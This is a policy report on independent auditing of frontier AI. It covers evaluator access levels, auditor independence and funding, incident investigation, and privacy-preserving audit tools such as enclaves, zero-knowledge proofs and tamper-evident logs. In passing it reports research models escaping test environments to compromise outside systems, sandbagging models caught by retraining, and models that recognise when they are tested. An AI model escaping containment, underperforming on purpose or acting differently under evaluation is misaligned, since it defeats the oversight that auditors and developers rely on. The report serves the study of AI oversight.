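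| Illinois SB 315 audits (from 2028) | An independent auditor, under access rules in the law | Every year | Not yet known | What the law's publication rules require |
| US federal testing | Government agencies: models before release | Voluntary submission, under pressure | No, unless testing continues after release | Almost nothing |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Voluntary promise | If the company's contract allows it | Whatever the company decides to publish |
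| FTC inquiry | FTC staff: subpoenaed documents and testimony | Possible unfair or deceptive practice | Through company records | Usually only what appears in a case or settlement |
| China's generative AI rules | Regulators: data sources, labeling rules and the workings of the algorithm | Filing or inspection | Yes | That a service has completed the process |

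## Proposals for giving independent auditors access

The White House has set December 31, 2026, as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The accord the companies signed in September doesn't specify what these auditors may see or what makes them independent. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed answers to both questions.

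### Three levels of access

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

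At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators query the model through an API before its release. They can read its reasoning, switch off its filters, and test a version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The company lists its safeguards and describes the model's training data in general terms. Evaluators with this access will probably find only obvious weaknesses, so Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.

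AL2 adds output probabilities, the responses of the safety filters, permission to retrain the model on the evaluators' own data, and a detailed description of the company's tests. Evaluators can then estimate a model's maximum capabilities more reliably.

AL3 adds access to the model's activations, more freedom to retrain the model, a breakdown of the training data, and the company's full test reports and transcripts. Evaluators can then search for hidden abilities and check the company's published results against the full reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

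Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and longer under AL3. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a long test can delay a release, and the company may change the model in the meantime, so the version tested differs from the one customers get.

Companies' main objection is that access creates security risks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, and record which files they open. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach".

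In the auditing games, retraining exposed a sandbagging model that the auditors had missed. AL2 is the first level that allows retraining, so this result supports the emphasis on AL2. But none of the three levels includes records of what real users ask, and evaluators need those records when they look for rare failures.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels apply to the whole company, because auditors can learn little from a well-guarded public chatbot about a riskier model that only staff use. For example, an unreleased model ran nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

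| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API, some internal documents, a few key staff | Standard tests found no dangerous abilities or glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company deliberately hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as it described, and customers use the model the auditor tested | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
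| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden a major training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

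The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. Its guess is that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Its dozens of authors include staff of METR and other evaluators, who would get work from such a system. Even so, several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing power.

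An auditor at either of the first two levels has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving it, and readers may not realize this. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when it offers only reasonable assurance. A company could advertise an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety, and few customers would know how little it covered.

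One of the paper's less prominent proposals is that auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors already do. This would help even at the lower levels, because a company could no longer improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

### Conditions for independence

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and SecureBio, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who led the audit of face classifiers.

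The letter says evaluators should not have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. Each company should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should get the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks, including private conversations with employees and direct contact with the board. They also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue even if their findings are unwelcome.

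Evaluators would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited process in which the company could remove certain material, including to protect "critical interests in intellectual property". Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so this condition might not have changed METR's report much. The letter doesn't say who decides whether an interest is critical. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests arbitration, which would at least take the final decision away from the company.

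The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. METR's investigators had admitted that this kind of pressure affected some of their judgment calls at OpenAI.

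Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and imposing waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors. If long waiting periods would exclude too many people, recent employees could still do narrow technical work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, so it suggests that lead auditors sign their findings.

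### Accreditation and its limits

In most places, anyone can offer AI audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes auditing as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation program for auditors, with specialties such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also proposes a body that would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

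Accreditation can show that auditors know the accepted methods, but those methods may not work well. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. In a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT's example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

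### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows that companies will open highly confidential records to outsiders, but it also shows the risks of letting companies choose and pay their auditors. The American energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore sometimes checked work it had helped design, and it risked losing large fees if it upset Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the oversight board and restricted such consulting. But companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticized audits for following checklists instead of looking for deeper problems.

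The best evidence for paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required industrial plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

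The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had an independent agency repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs.

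This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. Repeating the measurements may be the hardest change to copy in AI auditing. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two honest teams could test a chatbot for dangerous abilities and reach different conclusions, so a disagreement wouldn't show that one had been lenient. An oversight body would probably have to read the auditors' working papers as well as repeat their tests.

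An AI pool could get its money from a levy on developers, from insurers or from businesses that use the models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are so small that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require outside payment only from AAL-3 upward and recommends more research on how to arrange it. That may be too cautious, since payment by the client corrupted even the routine checks that the Gujarat auditors did. A pool alone wouldn't help an auditor who fears losing access. Someone other than the company must also assign the auditor and guarantee access.

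### Investigating an incident

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that research models left their intended test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could "discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened". Hugging Face did detect the intrusion into its own systems, but OpenAI held most of the records that explained it.

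To find root causes, investigators would need access that METR's investigators didn't have at OpenAI, including the right to search the company's systems, query the model involved, and examine its training and the company's safeguards. They would also need to see the alerts that staff received before the attack and interview the people who decided not to stop the tests.

Access for AI auditors could be modeled on air-accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's permission and demand records. It is separate from the agency that regulates aviation, and it publishes its conclusions. Manufacturers lend it specialists, who work under its direction. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces an unspoken reason companies refuse audits, the fear that the findings will be used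 against them in court. Injured people can still sue using other evidence.

The United States tried something similar for computer security when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 under an executive order. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telecommunications companies. An AI board would need to be established by law to be better protected from dismissal.

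It would also need to hear about incidents. Aviation authorities require reports of serious incidents as well as crashes, because near misses often give early warning. The state laws on frontier AI define incidents too narrowly for this purpose.

### Researchers nobody invited

Uninvited researchers have found problems that companies had little reason to look for, as in the audit of face classifiers. These researchers still risk losing their accounts or being sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and noted that many companies also block requests that could reveal safety problems.

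A safe harbor is a legal protection for people who follow certain rules. Several groups and individuals proposed one for research on AI risks when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments, according to its report *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Companies could promise this in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

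Someone looking for a way around a chatbot's safeguards behaves the same whether the purpose is research or crime. The paper therefore proposes that researchers be required to show afterward that they followed the rules, rather than receive immunity in advance. A company could still suspend an account that looked dangerous, but would have to restore it if the researcher's explanation proved sound. Personal data needs separate rules, because a researcher's good intentions don't protect the people whose records leak.

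Embedded evaluators can't replace these researchers. For example, someone might split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send them from several accounts. To test whether the company notices, a tester must look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment would spoil the test. A few embedded teams also can't cover every language, profession and kind of user. The AI Evaluator Forum itself describes embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

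### Four plans for federal law

Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues report that none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** would have required independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) when its sponsors introduced it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
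- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer that wanted to sell its model would then have a strong reason to provide whatever the regulator asked for.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

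The fourth plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training.

The SAFE AI Act offers the most direct solution to auditors' dependence on company invitations, because the evaluators would work for the government. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a company's own staff. Boeing employees represented the aviation regulator when certifying the plane, and in internal surveys 39% reported "undue pressure" from managers. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. But government agencies struggle to match the industry's salaries, and a White House might pressure their evaluators too.

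Auditors also need standards to check against. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. Without such standards, auditors under the FRONTIER Act might have to judge companies mainly by whether they kept their own promises.

People arguing over who may block a model could easily overlook what should be published. Under a licensing system, the public might learn only that a model had passed, as happens in China. Congress could avoid this by requiring the regulator to publish the tests it used, the main results and its reasons for approval, with redactions that a court could review.

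### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests. Anthropic could benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audit costs could stop some startups from launching products.

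Other critics fear that companies will write weak rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

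Amodei had already answered the general charge in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always supported well-considered regulation, even when critics accused it of capture. The November plan makes that reply somewhat more credible, because a government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's. The leaked bill gives lawmakers reason to read the company's wording closely. They could address the concern about startups by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier. They could also give companies no say in who audits them, which would make it harder for Anthropic or anyone else to capture the system.

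### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) identifies a problem that none of these plans solves by itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Apollo, which is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, is right about the timing. But OpenAI's staff had employee access and still let the tests continue after the June alert, so an embedded evaluator might have made the same mistake.

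The evidence is even weaker when models can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access for this reason. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable, since much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. Both measures would help, but access to activations didn't prevent false alarms in the sandbagging game.

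*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state their questions and what would count as a failure before they see any results, confirm that customers use the model they tested, and keep the freedom to widen the audit if something looks wrong. Auditors should also compare different sets of records, as METR did to find the gap in its transcripts. A contract that grants deep access but limits auditors to questions fixed in advance may therefore produce less useful evidence than one that grants shallower access and the right to follow up.

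The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model, filters or tools. It proposes certificates that name the exact version and safeguards tested and lapse when those change. But if only the company can see the changes, it decides when the certificate lapses. Automatic monitoring could alert the auditor directly, but someone would still have to judge which changes matter. With a few hundred specialists for the whole industry, auditors can't examine every update, and they should choose which ones to examine rather than leave that choice to the company.

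## Trials of inspection without disclosure

An auditor who never receives a company's data or model can't leak it or take it to a competitor. Several groups have built audit systems on this principle. The auditor and the company agree on a question, a computer works out the answer from the company's secret files, and the auditor gets only the answer.

Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for inspection without disclosure, compared the idea to a dog that sniffs bags for drugs so that guards don't have to search everyone's belongings. According to Trask's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the hard decision for a company becomes whether to let anyone ask a particular question, rather than whether to trust a researcher with its data.

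### Auditors have secrets too

If a company sees an auditor's test questions, the questions may end up in the training data for its next model, which could then pass because it was trained on them. A test about weapons may also contain dangerous information. Even the scoring method can be worth hiding. Volkswagen programmed some cars to detect the official emissions test and to control their emissions properly only during the test.

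*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The auditor may need the weights or the training data. The company needs to know that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, which it can check most easily by watching what the auditor types.

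Evaluators usually query a model through the company's own API, which keeps the model private but reveals the test questions to the company. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Their caution seems justified, since a study cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models it tested.

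Evaluators who hide their test from the company lose the help of its engineers, who often know best how to make their model misbehave. After METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the company knows.

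### The Dailymotion trial

OpenMined's trial with the French video site Dailymotion protected only the company's information. It grew out of the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist livestreamed an attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019. The group wanted outsiders to be able to study whether recommendation algorithms promote harmful content. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

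Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server running PySyft, OpenMined's free software. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers developed their code on mock data. They then proposed to test whether the algorithm gave extra exposure to sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers received the result.

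OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the video recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, and that the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn, which took part in the same program, spread its recommendations more evenly.

Totals can still give away personal data. Someone who learns a total for 1,000 users, and then the total for the same users minus one, knows the missing person's record. The software therefore used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result. For a simple count in which each person appears once, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

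√2/ε,

where ε is the part of a fixed "privacy budget" that the question uses up. If ε is 0.1, the noise is about 14. That hardly matters in a count of 100,000 people, but it makes a count of 20 useless. The data owner sets the budget. LinkedIn did so for its dataset of about 70 million rows, as OpenDP, the project that supplied the noise-adding software, reported. A company could therefore weaken an audit of a small minority by setting a tight budget, without refusing any question.

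The program began in September 2022, and its first phase ended on November 11, 2023, after four outside researchers had queried the two companies' data, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. Those 14 months included the time spent building the software. Beers and Toner report that the researchers and Dailymotion avoided the extensive legal review that sharing the data would have required.

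Dailymotion could refuse any question, and nobody could overrule it. The researchers also had to trust that it had loaded its real data and left nothing out.

### Secure enclaves

To hide the auditor's test as well, the two sides need a computer that neither can look inside. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs programs the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that no software can read.

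The auditor also needs to know what software the enclave is running, and remote attestation provides the evidence, even if the enclave is in a data center on another continent. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the fingerprints with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, makes sure the report is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that both sides agreed to. Neither side sends in its secrets until these checks pass.

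Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular program. It doesn't prove that the program is free of security holes or, by itself, that the company loaded the same model its customers use.

In 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for their real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving files and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving the evaluation.

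In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real secrets: Google could not see the test prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts.

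Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which could then be used to leak the other side's secrets. OpenMined's approach restricts hidden code to calling approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send anything out of the enclave.

Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild every piece of the software to confirm its fingerprint. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on some of the points that an enclave is supposed to settle. The pilot is good evidence that a company will put a commercial model into an enclave with someone else's secret test, but weaker evidence that the method would stop a company determined to cheat. *Double Blind Evals*,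 written mostly by people who work for Google or OpenMined, doesn't give the model's scores.

The evaluators had privacy, but no deeper access than sending prompts and reading answers. In principle, an enclave could also run code that retrains a model or reads its activations, but the pilot didn't try this.

Nvidia's H100 chips lose less than 5% of their performance in confidential computing mode, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports nearly normal speeds on newer chips after tuning. Model size is a more serious obstacle than speed. Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, ran on a single H100, while frontier models need many linked chips. The timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model, and researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by such indirect means. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as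 their next step.

### Proving a result without showing the model

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. It convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the vendor of the loan model wants to prove that its approved model really produced a refused applicant's score. It begins by publishing a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the vendor can't later find different weights that match it. When the applicant complains, the vendor proves that it knows weights W that match the commitment and satisfy

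y = F(W, x),

where x is the application, y is the score and F is the model's arithmetic. For a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, the random starting number also has to come from someone else, as *Sable* (2026) specifies. Otherwise the company could keep trying numbers until it got an answer it liked.

Checking a proof can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

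A(Br) = Cr.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications, while the test takes 48 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2³¹, a false claim passes less than once in two billion tries. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests of this kind and hide the matrices from the verifier.

Producing a proof can be slow. A system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.36 seconds. The paper proposes a faster method that checks only some paths through the network. Checking then takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows to 3.4 megabytes, reveals a few of the weights and gives a weaker guarantee.

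*Sable* reports that earlier systems took under 15 minutes to prove each answer from models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs about training for models in the same size range, but it estimates the times by adding up results from tests of single operations. Frontier models are growing toward trillions of parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work. *Sable* and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) are aimed at the models that companies sell.

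Rounding is another difficulty. AI chips round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. The same prompt can therefore produce a different word, which changes every word after it. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the company must either serve customers a version of the model that uses it or prove a calculation slightly different from the one that produced their answers.

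### Proving a limit on unfairness

The vendor could also prove that its committed model, run on 1,540 test applicants, approved two groups at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. The proof would cover every run and the final count without revealing the individual decisions. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 7 billion parameters, proving the runs alone would take one machine about a week. Loan models are usually far smaller, so proving their runs should be much quicker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a related proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose.

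Bucknall and colleagues point out that two proposals for zero-knowledge audits let the company see the whole audit. A vendor that knew the 1,540 applicants in advance could adjust its model to treat only them fairly. If the vendor must commit to the model before the auditor picks the applicants, it can't do this or falsify individual answers afterward. The commitment also helps with models that change after an audit, because the bank could demand occasional proofs that the same model is still scoring real applicants.

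But the proof covers only those 1,540 people, so the usual margin of error still applies. It also doesn't cover the bank's cut-off or cases where staff overrule the score, unless the agreed calculation includes them.

### Missing data and unasked questions

A company can commit to an incomplete dataset and then prove true statements about it. If it trained on pirated books but leaves them out of the committed data, it can still prove that the committed data contains no pirated books. A proof of every training step would expose the omission, because it would have to show that the committed data produced the model, but it would take vastly more computation than a proof of one answer. Usage records are even harder to verify, because no calculation on the remaining records can show that someone deleted others. An auditor needs a separate record to compare them with, as METR had at OpenAI.

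Searching hidden data is also difficult. OpenMined and EleutherAI tested such a search on more than 200,000 training documents, with an evaluator using keywords to look for three biological agents. They already knew which documents were relevant, so they could measure what the search missed. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* reports that a search for "subtilis", a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents. A search for "influenza" found 57%, and only about one in five of the documents it returned was relevant.

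In a real audit, the evaluator would not know these figures. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator couldn't read the documents to think of better search terms.

*Auditor in a Box* proposes putting an open-weight language model inside an enclave to read the company's files and answer agreed questions. The enclave could limit each answer to yes or no, so very little could leak. But the company could practice on its own copy of the model until it found text that made the model answer incorrectly. The paper also acknowledges that fixed questions miss unforeseen problems and work the company does elsewhere. A human evaluator would therefore enter the company, choose the questions, and return regularly to look for new ones and confirm that the old checks are still connected to the real systems.

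### Which objections remain

Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. Their conclusion is largely right for stored records such as Dailymotion's, and for models small enough to run in an enclave today. It is premature for the largest models, and companies can still reasonably worry about undiscovered flaws in the chips.

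Sometimes the answer to an auditor's question is itself what the company wants to keep secret. An auditor who asks what share of a model's training data came from a certain website would learn the kind of information that xAI refused to publish. Encryption can't determine whether the auditor should have that information. These tools also don't reduce a company's fear of lawsuits.

Companies can also still refuse questions. Beers and Toner want legislation that would make companies answer the important ones. They point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives that decision to a regulator. A regulator could approve a question and order the platform to run it on a server like Dailymotion's. The platform would then have few grounds for saying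 that the research endangers its secrets.

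## What logs can and cannot reconstruct

A company can answer an auditor's question about a past decision only if it recorded enough at the time. Good records let an auditor establish what a system did and usually which part of it went wrong. They help much less in explaining why a learned model responded as it did.

### A full record of one refusal

Suppose the bank that refused the car loan had used an AI agent to handle the application. The agent fetched the applicant's credit file, sent the figures to the vendor's scoring model and drafted a letter for a loan officer to approve. A useful audit trail for this decision would contain the following.

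| What to record | Entry for this loan |
|---|---|
| Time | Agent started at 14:02:11 and finished at 14:02:19 |
| Input | The application exactly as submitted |
| Data sources consulted | A full copy of the credit file the agent received |
| Versions | Scoring model 4.2, the agent's language model, and version 17 of its prompt |
| Settings | Refuse below an 80% chance of repayment; the agent's randomness setting |
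| Tool calls | Request for the credit file; figures sent to the scoring model |
| Output | A 77% chance of repayment, a recommendation to refuse, and a draft letter |
| Human review | Officer 118 opened the case at 14:09:40 and approved the refusal at 14:09:46 |

This record would settle some of the applicant's questions but not others.

| Question | Does the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the bank use the income the applicant reported? | Yes |
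| Did the agent pass the right figures to the scoring model? | Yes |
| Was the credit file correct? | No, it shows only what the file contained |
| Did other applicants face the same cut-off? | Only if the auditor can see their records too |
| Did the officer think about the case? | Partly; six seconds suggests not |
| Would a newer car have changed the result? | Only if the auditor can run the model again |
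| Why did the model arrive at 77%? | No |

Real logs often contain less. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that finds gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act. The software checks that a log includes the system's identity and version, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Recording only a reference to the input is risky, because someone may have since updated the file it points to.

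Records of an agent's actions can also omit who authorized those actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user's request justified sending it to that recipient or which policy allowed it. A security standard from the nonprofit OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision.

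Keeping everything forever would be a poor solution, because the bank would build up copies of thousands of people's credit files and a detailed record of how its staff work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limits on who can see such records and a way to extract only what a particular dispute requires.

A complete log can also be too long and muddled to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best model located the problems in only 11% of 148 agent records that experts had annotated. Models have improved a lot since then, but a log is still easier for people and software to follow if it marks where each step begins, what went into it and what it changed.

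### Running the decision again

An auditor can check part of a record by replay, running the same version of the system on the same input with the same settings. Suppose a log shows that scoring model 4.2 gave an applicant 77%. If replay gives 77% again, the recorded score is consistent with that model. The auditor can then change one input, such as the age of the car, and see whether the decision changes.

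A small scoring model is easy to rerun as long as the vendor keeps every version. A bank that uses a language model through an API has no copy of it, and the developer may retire that model before a dispute reaches court. METR's investigators could not rerun the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A vendor could also supply a different model under the old version number, though a cryptographic commitment made when the original model was in use would expose the switch.

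A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an exact replay requires a record of the random starting number. Even then, rounding on AI chips can make the replay diverge from the original. Suppose each token has a 99.9% chance of matching the original if all the earlier ones matched. The chance of reproducing a 500-token letter exactly is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. For an agent that produced 5,000 tokens while working on the case, the chance is less than 1%.

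The auditor could instead replay the case 100 times. If the agent recommends refusal 98 times, the original result was probably not due to chance. If it recommends refusal only 55 times, the applicant might well have got the loan on another run, and the bank has to explain why its agent gives different recommendations on the same case.

The data may have changed too. If the applicant has paid off a debt since the refusal, a replay that fetches today's credit file might end in approval. The record therefore needs copies of everything the agent's tools returned, so that the replay can give the agent the old answers. This fails if the agent makes a request it did not make the first time, because the record contains no answer to it.

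### Detecting later changes to a log

A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to edit its logs. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. It uses hashes, the same short fingerprints that secure enclaves use to identify software, and works as follows:

1. The system writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry and calculates a hash of that entry together with the first hash.
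3. It continues in the same way, so that each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator.
5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the hash the outsider holds.

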